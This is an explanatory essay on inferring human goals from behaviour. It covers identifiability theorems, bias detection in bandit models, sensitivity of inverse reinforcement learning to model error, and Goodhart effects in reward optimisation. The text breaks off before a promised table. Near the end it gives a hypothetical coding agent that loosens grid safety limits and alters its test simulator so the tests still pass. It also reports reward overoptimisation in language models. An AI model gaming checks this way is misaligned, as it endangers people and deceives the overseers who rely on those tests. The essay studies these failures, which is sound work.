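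The remaining step is a conjecture that the sensible account is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly by pointing to how intricate biases are. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate goals from errors.

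These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the absurd pairs. Every absurd pair contains the full policy, which is also complicated. If people's behaviour really comes from something like goals and a planner, the sensible account could be the shortest program that produces it. However, the policy is the same whether anchoring counts as a bias or as a taste. The distinction is extra information that a program can leave out if it only has to reproduce behaviour. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved.

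### How people manage to judge one another

People judge one another's mistakes all the time, apparently without much trouble, and they tend to agree. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on the planner–reward model, observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a human value.

The theorem still holds, and it applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One might be that people who say a task matters to them but leave it until the last day have usually procrastinated. An assistant with the same assumptions could reach the same judgements.

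There is some experimental evidence of shared standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers let them reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit. Treating the first choice as the mistake and the revision as the correction is also a normative assumption. The revision is also behaviour, and some participants may have changed their choices only to look consistent.

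People do not always agree on how to explain behaviour or which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of consistency. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever builds normative assumptions into an assistant therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use.

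### Speech, regret and the workings of the mind

The theorem also covers what people say and write, which an assistant could learn from, because speaking and writing are kinds of behaviour. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest explanations of everything people have ever written is that they are always rational and say whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician might. Under that explanation, when Alice says the paper matters to her, the assistant learns only that she found it useful to say so.

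Armstrong thinks a small number of normative assumptions might be enough to tell biases from preferences. Programmers could label a few cases of each. The assistant might then learn to read psychology papers and novels as evidence about people's minds, and work out the rest. In a more pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste and quite different from hindsight bias. The assistant would then get the labelled cases right and new ones wrong. The theorem doesn't settle which scenario is true, and the natural way to find out is to try to learn biases from data.

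Regret seems to be more direct evidence of a mistake, but people sometimes express regret only to be polite, and they sometimes regret sensible gambles that they lost. *Normative assumptions* suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. The first method assumes that their answers are correct. The second requires a way to identify genuine regret beforehand, because otherwise nobody would know which physical signs to look for.

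A reader of Armstrong's essay proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, so this comparison could expose present bias. It should reduce the assumptions an assistant needs, but the assistant would still have to decide whether actions or stated preferences are closer to the person's goals, and a bias that affected both equally would look like a preference.

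The theorem concerns only what people do, so knowledge of how someone's mind works is a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand, the reward functions in these two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

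Her decision procedure could show which it is. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it's below 50%. She calls either way, but anyone who could read the procedure could tell whether she wanted to win or lose. This only works if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brain activity has no such labels, so someone has to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a desire. The theorem doesn't apply once we look inside the mind, but interpreting what we find there takes another assumption.

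### When a biased person acts exactly like an unbiased one

Even with the right normative assumptions, an assistant may be unable to detect a bias. Suppose it knows someone's goal and how she learns, and only needs to find out whether she sees the results of her choices accurately. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice.

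In each round, a person picks one of several options, which succeeds or fails with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She chooses by Thompson sampling, drawing a random guess at each option's success rate from her current beliefs and picking the option with the highest guess. She therefore favours options that seem to work but sometimes tries uncertain ones. The assistant sees which options she picks, but not whether they succeed.

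Biechy and colleagues first consider a static bias, which distorts results in the same way whatever she believes. She sees a real success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. To her, each option therefore seems to succeed at the rate

apparent rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

If u is 0.9, v is 0.3 and the true rate is 0.5, the apparent rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. She'll behave exactly like an unbiased person for whom the option really succeeds 60% of the time. To prove this, Biechy and colleagues follow the two people round by round. Both people start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each option. They are then equally likely to see a success, so their beliefs keep evolving in the same way.

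An assistant can't tell which of these two explanations is right by watching her choose. If it starts with even odds that she's biased, it will still have even odds after a million rounds. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, no method that relies on the records alone can be right more than half the time in both.

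Biechy and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations of up to 800 rounds. Two kinds of trained classifier and the theoretically best rule were all right about 50% of the time, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better in a similar test. But an observer that could also see the outcomes learned to tell the two people apart.

How much this matters depends on the bias. If u is greater than v, as in the example, better options still look better to her, so the assistant can learn which option suits her best, though it may misjudge by how much. If v is greater than u, the order reverses. With u at 0.3 and v at 0.8, an option that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 40%, while one that succeeds 20% appears to succeed 70%. She'll come to favour the worse option, and her choices will look just like those of someone who has found the better one.

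### Testing for bias by making things fail

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, can change over time. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident a person is in an option, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes, so she can get stuck on a poor option for good. In a simulation with four options, after 1,000 rounds, simulated people with this bias fell short of what they would have earned by always picking the best option by 17 times as much as unbiased ones did.

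The same stubbornness lets an assistant detect the bias. If an option people trust suddenly fails every time, an unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a person with confirmation bias keeps seeing successes and keeps picking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of forced failures can separate the two with any desired accuracy, if the person is confident enough in the option beforehand. For one set of conditions, their formula guaranteed 95% accuracy after 260 failures, but in simulations about 16 were enough. A gentler version lets people choose freely and makes the option fail whenever they pick it. This version took 27 rounds and gave unbiased people 9.6 forced failures on average.

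The test can be useless against a static bias. If v is 0, she always recognises a failure, so forced failures look the same to her as to an unbiased person. If v is 0.3, as in the example, she would see about three in ten forced failures as successes. That would give the assistant some evidence, but Biechy and colleagues do not show how much testing it would take. They also leave open whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. So there is no single bias for which they prove both that passive observation fails and that testing reliably works.

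The test also depends on everyone wanting successes. Someone who keeps going back to a cafe after a run of bad meals may have confirmation bias, or she may like the owner, and the test would label her biased either way. More tests can't fully solve this, because her responses to them are part of her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the whole policy. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, risk preferences or changing goals could also explain people's choices, and that their guarantees hold only if the model of the person is right.

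Making things fail to study someone also raises an ethical question. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate most users and drive some away, and the unbiased ones would gain nothing from it. Biechy and colleagues write that assistants should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and evidence that people can verify. However, people who consent will know that some failures may be staged, which gives them good reason to discount those failures, so unbiased people might keep picking the option too. Showing them genuine evidence against it would avoid this problem, but the assistant may not have any.

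## How much error in the model can goal inference tolerate?

Even with sensible normative assumptions, a decision model will be at least slightly wrong about any real person. If nearly correct models reliably led to nearly correct reward functions, developers could keep improving their models and expect the inferred goals to improve too. Published results on this seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers made different assumptions. Some proofs show that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference, while another shows that under certain conditions it can't. In simulations, some errors hardly matter and others make inference worse than useless.

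### A tiny error with a huge effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a decision model by its KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

divergence = sum over actions of P(person takes it) × log(P(person takes it) / P(model says she takes it))

The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and about 0.02 if someone picks A over B 90% of the time and the model predicts 95%. In the analysis, the assistant picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. A few numbers, called parameters, specify that function, and the error in the inferred goal is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

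Their first theorem is discouraging because it shows that a tiny error in the decision model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any decision model, any record of choices on a continuous scale and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, but whose true and inferred rewards are separated by more than half the largest possible squared distance.

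Their example can be pictured as a dial that runs from 0 to 1. Some people like low settings and others like high ones, and the assistant assumes that everyone chooses by the Boltzmann formula. This is true except that people who like very low settings are also very strongly drawn to a tiny stretch of the dial right next to 1. The stretch is so narrow that they seldom land in it, so the model is nearly perfect. But if the only choice the assistant sees is a setting of 1, it will conclude that the person likes high settings when she likes low ones.

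Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to occur exactly at the observed data. The data are also unusual, since most of her choices would fall elsewhere, even though she is more strongly drawn to the observed setting than to any other single point. The theorem therefore rules out an unconditional guarantee but doesn't show that ordinary biases cause such failures.

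### When small errors stay small

Their second theorem gives a guarantee for decision models that are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as the parameters move away from the values that best explain an action, the action must become steadily harder to explain, at some minimum rate. A constant, c, measures that rate. The theorem then says that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

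where the average covers only the situations the person actually gets into.

With plenty of data, the inferred reward fits the person's choices best, and the true reward fits them worse by at most the divergence. Log-concavity means that a reward function far from the best-fitting one must fit a lot worse, so the true reward can't be far from the inferred one.

For example, suppose A is worth 3 more than B to someone whose beta is 0.73. She'll pick A 90% of the time. An assistant that assumes a beta of 1 will infer a difference of 2.2, a squared error of about 0.64. If the assistant considers only differences up to 3, c is about 0.045 and the theorem bounds the squared error at 1.04, which is fairly tight. If it considers differences up to 6, 2/c rises from 44 to about 800. People choose almost the same way whether their preference is strong or very strong, so a small error in the model can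 cause a large error in the inferred difference.

Log-concavity fails if an action is good when some reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Hong and colleagues construct a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6. They think log-concavity holds for many natural biases, and offer experiments as support. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has established whether it usually holds.

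The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose a person discounts the future exponentially and the assistant has the wrong discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Hong and colleagues prove that

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × gap between the discount factors / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 8 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 640. By comparison, if someone always took the same one of four actions and the model expected her to choose at random, the divergence would be only 1.4. To bring the limit down to 1, the assistant would have to know her discount factor to within about 0.0003. The actual divergence may be far below 640, but the formula doesn't show that it is.

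### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

So Hong and colleagues also ran experiments. In three grids, each 8 squares by 4, a simulated person tries to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava. A waypoint is worth 1, but anyone who enters it stays there. About 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. The assistant knows all of this except the goal's value, which it must pick from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

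The simulated people had one of two biases. Some underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when someone who judged that risk accurately would have settled for the waypoint. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The assistant assumed that both groups were noisy but unbiased. In all three grids, small divergences from the assistant's model led to small errors in the goal's inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

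The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged how much thrust they needed, and others were still learning the game.

For the most realistic test, ten people played a simplified version of the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the "true" person. Like the players, the program handled gravity badly and often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. The assistant's decision model mixed this program with a near-optimal player. As the researchers increased the program's share of the mixture, the error in the inferred position fell. They saw no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a disastrous error in the inference.

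This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The mixture always moves straight towards the right answer, whereas psychologists who improve a model of people may fix one mistake and leave another that the first had been cancelling out. The target was also a single program trained on pooled data, not ten individuals. And the assistant had to find only one number, without having to work out whether the players wanted to land at all.

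### Errors that more data can't fix

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An assistant with unlimited data must be guaranteed to infer a reward function that makes the same plans optimal as the true one. They also consider a more demanding version, which requires the two reward functions to rank all possible plans in the same order.

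The optimal-choice model fails with any error. It assumes people take all of the best actions and no others, so it gets the best actions wrong if they ever do anything else. The Boltzmann model tolerates more error. It correctly infers the optimal plans of anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the rest. The exact probabilities don't matter. This covers many careless people, but not Alice, who relaxes on most days when she would be better off writing.

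The Boltzmann model is certain to rank all plans correctly only if it has no errors except in beta. The true beta can depend on what the person wants, as long as it stays the same from one situation to the next. Maximum causal entropy has the same tolerance, but only for errors in the size of its randomness bonus.

All these results require the assistant to know the person's discount factor and the dynamics of her surroundings (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome). If it has either wrong, the goal it infers may not even lead to the right optimal plans, whichever of the three standard models it uses. The same is true of almost any model in which people discount exponentially and care about expected reward.

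The proof uses the adjustment described earlier, called potential shaping, in which Alice gets a bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it. The bonus and penalty cancel out at only one discount factor.

Suppose a woman can walk straight home or go through a park, which takes an extra step. Going straight home is worth 0 to her, entering the park is worth −1 and leaving it is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.95, but the assistant assumes 0.99. It sees that she usually walks straight home and correctly infers that the detour is worth 1 less. However, many reward functions give that total, including one that assigns 98 to entering the park and −100 to leaving it, since 98 − 0.99 × 100 = −1. At her true discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth 98 − 0.95 × 100 = 3, so the park would be the better route.

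Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because larger bonuses and charges can make up for the smaller gap. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be nearly right even when the two factors are nearly equal. They had suggested in 2023 that it presumably would be. The proof uses a measure of distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all plans identically, 1 when the rankings are exactly reversed, and about 0.5 for almost any two reward functions picked at random. With any error in the discount factor, however small, the assistant can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

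The same result provably holds for errors about dynamics, meaning where each action leads. Suppose a floor is slippery, so someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. If she loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for either diagonal move, stepping right earns her 1 point on average. On this floor, she behaves exactly like someone who earns 1 point for any move to the right. On a dry floor, where a step right always moves them straight right, the first person would avoid stepping right and the second would seek it out. An assistant that wrongly believes the slippery floor is dry can't tell which of them it is watching.

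Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the observed behaviour, such as those from seeing only a sample of someone's choices. If beta is 1, a person picks A 50.25% of the time when A is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time when B is worth 0.01 more. Even a small error in the data or the model could therefore hide which option she prefers. This example isn't very worrying, because someone so close to indifferent loses little if the assistant gets it wrong. But Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even when reward functions with tiny values are excluded, because large rewards can still nearly cancel out, as the bonus and the charge do in the park.

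### Biased people treated as merely noisy

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared a wide range of biases in simulated people. It used simulated people because nobody knows real people's reward functions, so inferences about them couldn't be checked.

They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values each situation she could be in:

value of a situation = the highest, over all actions, of the expected (reward now + discount factor × value of the next situation)

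Each bias is a change to one part of this equation, with a setting that controls its strength.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the highest value | Favour higher values without always choosing the highest | Random error, as in the Boltzmann formula |
| Chances of each outcome | Make likely outcomes seem more certain | Illusion of control |
| Chances of each outcome | Make good outcomes seem more or less likely | Optimism or pessimism |
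| Reward now | Count losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding present and future reward | Count mainly the best single moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Weight on the future | Lower the discount factor, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. After watching a simulated person, the assistant gave each reward function a probability. Chan and colleagues scored the assistant by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an assistant that is confident in a wrong reward function gets a high score.

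The assistant did much worse when it used the Boltzmann formula, which treated people's biases as random noise, than when it knew their biases. It could even do worse than if it had just kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. The assistant infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more.

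But the assistant didn't need an exact model of the bias. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength worked much better than using the Boltzmann formula. Assuming a related type of bias also helped. When people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, it was better to assume that they had a low discount factor than that they were merely noisy. The same was true with the two biases swapped. This suggests that knowing which biases people have matters more than measuring them precisely, though the evidence so far comes only from simulated people with one bias each.

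Errors in strength can also be lopsided. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that overestimating how rational people are can badly damage the inferred reward. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an assistant knows that one of two options is worth 1 more to someone, but not which. Her beta is 1, so she picks the better one 73% of the time. The assistant sees a single choice:

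| Beta the assistant assumes | Probability it gives to the option she picked | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.35 |
| None, because it ignores her choice | 50% | 0.69 |

An assistant that underestimates beta by a factor of five learns too little from her choice. One that overestimates it by the same factor is almost certain of the wrong answer 27% of the time, and would do better to ignore her choice. This is compatible with the proof that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong beta, which assumes unlimited data. After enough choices, even the overconfident assistant would settle on the right option, so the risk is greatest when an assistant draws conclusions from only a few.

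### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tried except loss aversion could, at some strength, make inference more accurate than it was with perfectly rational people, provided the assistant knew the bias exactly. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. But rational people often do the same thing whatever their goals are, and in those cases the assistant can't infer their goals from their behaviour.

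The simplest case is a choice between an option worth nothing and one worth some unknown positive amount. A rational person always picks the second, whether it is worth 1 or 100. A Boltzmann chooser picks it more often the more it is worth, so an assistant that knows her beta can work out the second option's value from how often she mistakenly picks the first.

They saw the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars in the right-hand lane while keeping up her speed. The assistant has to infer how much she cares about speed, out of four possibilities. The researchers varied how many steps ahead she plans, and the assistant knew that number.

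| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward weights (1 is a perfect match) | Performance when planning with the inferred weights (1 is optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The assistant learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, because she merged no matter how much she cared about speed. Its log loss was close to 1.386, the value for guessing evenly among four possibilities. When the driver planned only three or five steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared a lot about speed, so the assistant could tell that she did.

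The last two columns come from a different inference method, which the researchers started at the true weights to stop it from getting stuck on a poor answer, so these results may overstate how well it works. In these columns, a more accurate reward doesn't always lead to better driving, since performance was highest at five steps, not three. The benefit also depends on knowing the driver's horizon, because an assistant that mistook the short-sighted driver for a far-sighted one could misread her swerve.

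### Why the results differ

The optimistic and pessimistic results are about different problems:

| | Which reward functions are possible | What counts as an error | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The data single out one best-fitting reward; the tests had one unknown number | Distance between reward parameters | Average over data sets, if the model is log-concave |
| Skalse and Abate | Any reward function, unless stated otherwise | Difference in how rewards rank plans | Guarantee for every possible goal |
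| Chan and colleagues | A short list, 64 in the main experiment | Low probability on the true reward | Average over simulated people |

The most important difference is which reward functions the assistant considers. It can be misled about the park only if it considers it possible that the woman gains 98 by entering and loses 100 by leaving. In the grids that Hong and colleagues used, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the assistant could not infer such a pair of rewards. Chan and colleagues' assistant also knew which three situations could carry a reward. This helps explain why it could do well with a wrong discount factor, even though Skalse and Abate proved that no discount error is safe in general. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the possible rewards are restricted. For example, if only a single step can ever earn a reward, the discount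 factor no longer affects which plans are best. But restricting the rewards helps only if the assistant still considers the true one.

The apparent size of an error also depends on how the distance between the inferred and true rewards is measured. If an assistant infers a reward function that is exactly twice the true one, it will rank every plan correctly, but Hong and colleagues' measure can make the error look large. If the true values are tiny and the assistant gets every sign wrong, it will rank every plan in reverse, but the error will look small. A small distance on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. Hong and colleagues chose it because they wanted a result that didn't depend on where the assistant would later use the reward, and some environments can magnify even a slight disagreement.

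Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, so a single strange goal can break a guarantee. They don't establish how often an assistant would infer a bad reward function, and a preference for simple reward functions would probably rule out the 98 and the −100. Hong and colleagues average over the data a person might produce, and Chan and colleagues also average over simulated people. Averages describe typical performance better, but they can obscure rare disasters, and their accuracy depends on whether the simulated people resemble real ones.

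Finally, some errors do no harm until circumstances change. If the assistant keeps assuming a discount factor of 0.99 and plans the same walk, it will still send the woman straight home, because the mistake in its reward function cancels out the mistake in its discount factor. But if a friend moves into a house in the park, so that the woman can end her walk there, the assistant will send her to the park. It expects her to gain a reward of 98 without the later loss of 100, when her true reward for going there is −1.

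Correcting the discount factor alone wouldn't prevent this. At 0.95, a reward of 94 for entering and −100 for leaving also fits her behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three standard models, even an assistant with exactly the right decision model may infer a reward that doesn't carry over to an environment with different dynamics. In the worst case, the inferred reward ranks plans there in exactly the reverse of their true order.

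An assistant can tolerate a fair amount of error in its model of how people choose if their goals are already roughly known and it stays in the setting where it observed them. A route planner comes close to this, since travellers want to arrive and it mainly has to learn how they weigh time against comfort. A general-purpose assistant must consider many more possible goals, and it's supposed to help in situations where nobody has observed the person choosing.

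## What happens when an assistant pursues a goal it has inferred wrongly?

An assistant that has misjudged someone's goals does little harm until it acts. It then looks for the option that scores highest on the inferred reward function, and the highest-scoring options tend to be ones it has overrated. A more thorough search finds more overrated options.

### Why searching harder makes the error bigger

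Suppose an assistant picks videos for Alice. Each video has some lasting value to her, v, and some temptation, t, which makes her more likely to click but costs her sleep or work. Her clicks track v + t, while her welfare is v − t. The assistant takes her clicks as her preferences and picks the video with the highest v + t. Assume that v and t are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, so a video picked at random is worth 0 to her on average. Then

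expected welfare = click signal × (variance of v − variance of t) / (variance of v + variance of t)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 for value and 2 for temptation, the fraction is (1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6, so each extra point of click signal costs Alice 0.6 points of welfare.

| Standard deviation of value | Standard deviation of temptation | Expected welfare from the top video of 10 | Expected welfare from the top video of 1,000 |
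|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2.06 | −4.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1.03 | +2.17 |

The assistant makes the same mistake in both rows. In the first row, she would be better off with a random video, and a bigger library makes things worse. In the second row, the assistant still helps her because the videos differ more in value than in temptation.

Random error is much less harmful. Suppose no video is tempting, and Alice's clicks track v plus passing moods with a standard deviation of 2. The top video of 1,000 then gives her +1.45 on average. If the assistant averages 100 observations of each video, the moods mostly cancel out and this rises to +3.18, close to the maximum of +3.24. Temptation doesn't cancel out, because it pushes her clicks the same way every time, so more data only makes the assistant surer of which videos she can't resist.

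The harm also depends on temptation hurting Alice as much as it attracts her. If temptation were harmless, her welfare would be v, and the top video of 1,000 in the first row would give her +1.45 as well. The assistant would still be helping her, but inefficiently.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In this example, searching harder either always helps or always hurts. Goodhart's law, by contrast, usually describes measures that help at first and fail later. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four versions of the law distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant. The examples below apply them to inferred preferences.

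In regressional Goodhart, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so error usually inflates the highest score. An assistant that books the restaurant with the highest inferred score will tend to find a good one, but not as good as it predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this version as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule shows how much to lower the score. But that requires a correct model of the errors, which an assistant with the wrong model of how people choose lacks.

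In extremal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. If someone always picks the spicier of two dishes on ordinary menus, an assistant may infer that she always prefers more spice and, if it can order from any kitchen in the city, send her something too spicy to eat. This version is harder to anticipate because the correlation can break down sharply and with little warning.

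Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Someone might stay up late whenever she's enjoying a novel. An assistant that has learned to infer enjoyment from late nights could try to please her by keeping her awake.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the measure. If a shopping assistant treats time spent on a product page as a sign of interest, sellers can profit by making their pages confusing.

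The distribution of errors determines whether extreme optimisation merely stops helping or does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the danger is greater when errors have a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. For example, suppose 99 in 100 videos have no temptation and the rest have a temptation of 10. A random video is worth −0.1 to Alice on average. The top video of 10 is worth about +0.4, because most sets of 10 contain no tempting video. The top video of 1,000 is worth about −8.5, because a set that large almost certainly contains several. A developer who tested the assistant on 10 videos at a time would conclude that clicks were a good guide to Alice's welfare.

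### When does more optimisation start to hurt?

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this rise and fall happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. They gave each world a random true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, then optimised each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The figure includes even tiny falls, and the proxies were mixtures of random reward functions, not rewards inferred from biased people's choices, so it isn't an estimate of how often assistants will go wrong.

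The explanation is geometric. We can picture every possible policy as a point in a walled field, where the proxy and the true reward each increase in some direction. Walking in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. But the walker eventually hits a wall, because no policy can do everything at once. The walker can then increase the proxy only by moving along the wall, which may lower the true reward.

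This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the proxy points due north, and the true goal lies somewhere within 30 degrees of north. A wall forces the walker to head 70 degrees east of north. The walker is still making some progress north, but if the true goal lies 30 degrees west of north, the walker is now 100 degrees off course and losing ground. In general, a step is safe as long as

rate at which the proxy rises > sin(largest possible angle between proxy and true goal) × fastest possible rate

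The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. Along the wall, the proxy rises at 0.34 of its fastest rate, which is less than 0.5, so the walker should stop on reaching the wall.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as continuing would reduce the reward under at least one possible true goal, even if the reward would still rise under most of them. It also needs an upper limit on the angle, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. An estimate based on the amount of data could easily miss a bias that affects all the data.

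In the classic language-model study, from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those. The scores the stand-in gave the optimised models rose at first, roughly with the square root of how far the models had moved from their starting point, and then levelled off or fell.

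Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much further a developer can safely optimize against a reward model that has learned from more data. A judge model with 70 billion parameters compared pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers recorded the highest score that the judge gave for any number of candidates. This peak grew extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

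The same pattern held when the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the verdicts. This suggests that the pattern would survive careless rating, but the experiment could not test the effect of biased rating because it treated the judge's scores as the truth. If the judge were biased, more verdicts would teach the small models its bias more accurately.

Some newer training methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, while others generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation persists in both, and can begin before training has gone through the data once.

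A theoretical result suggests that much more capable systems could do much more damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is itself no higher than what an agent could achieve by acting blindly. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain an amount of information about people's true preferences that grows in proportion to

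1 / (chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome)

Any exact outcome is very hard to bring about in a complex world, so the proxy would need an enormous amount of information. One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, though an incompetent agent couldn't do either.

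The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about the others, or at least about those outside a known group of similar outcomes. Human preferences are more structured than that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem, but they leave a full treatment to later work. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent can do better than acting blindly even with a proxy that carries very little information, if it optimises the proxy gently enough.

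### When people keep watching but wish they hadn't

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider an online platform that sincerely wants to make people happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after watching a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

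In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the forward-looking side decides. That side stays interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all,

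expected welfare = (average value of an item − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

expected items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here are some results when an item is worth 2 on average and W is 1:

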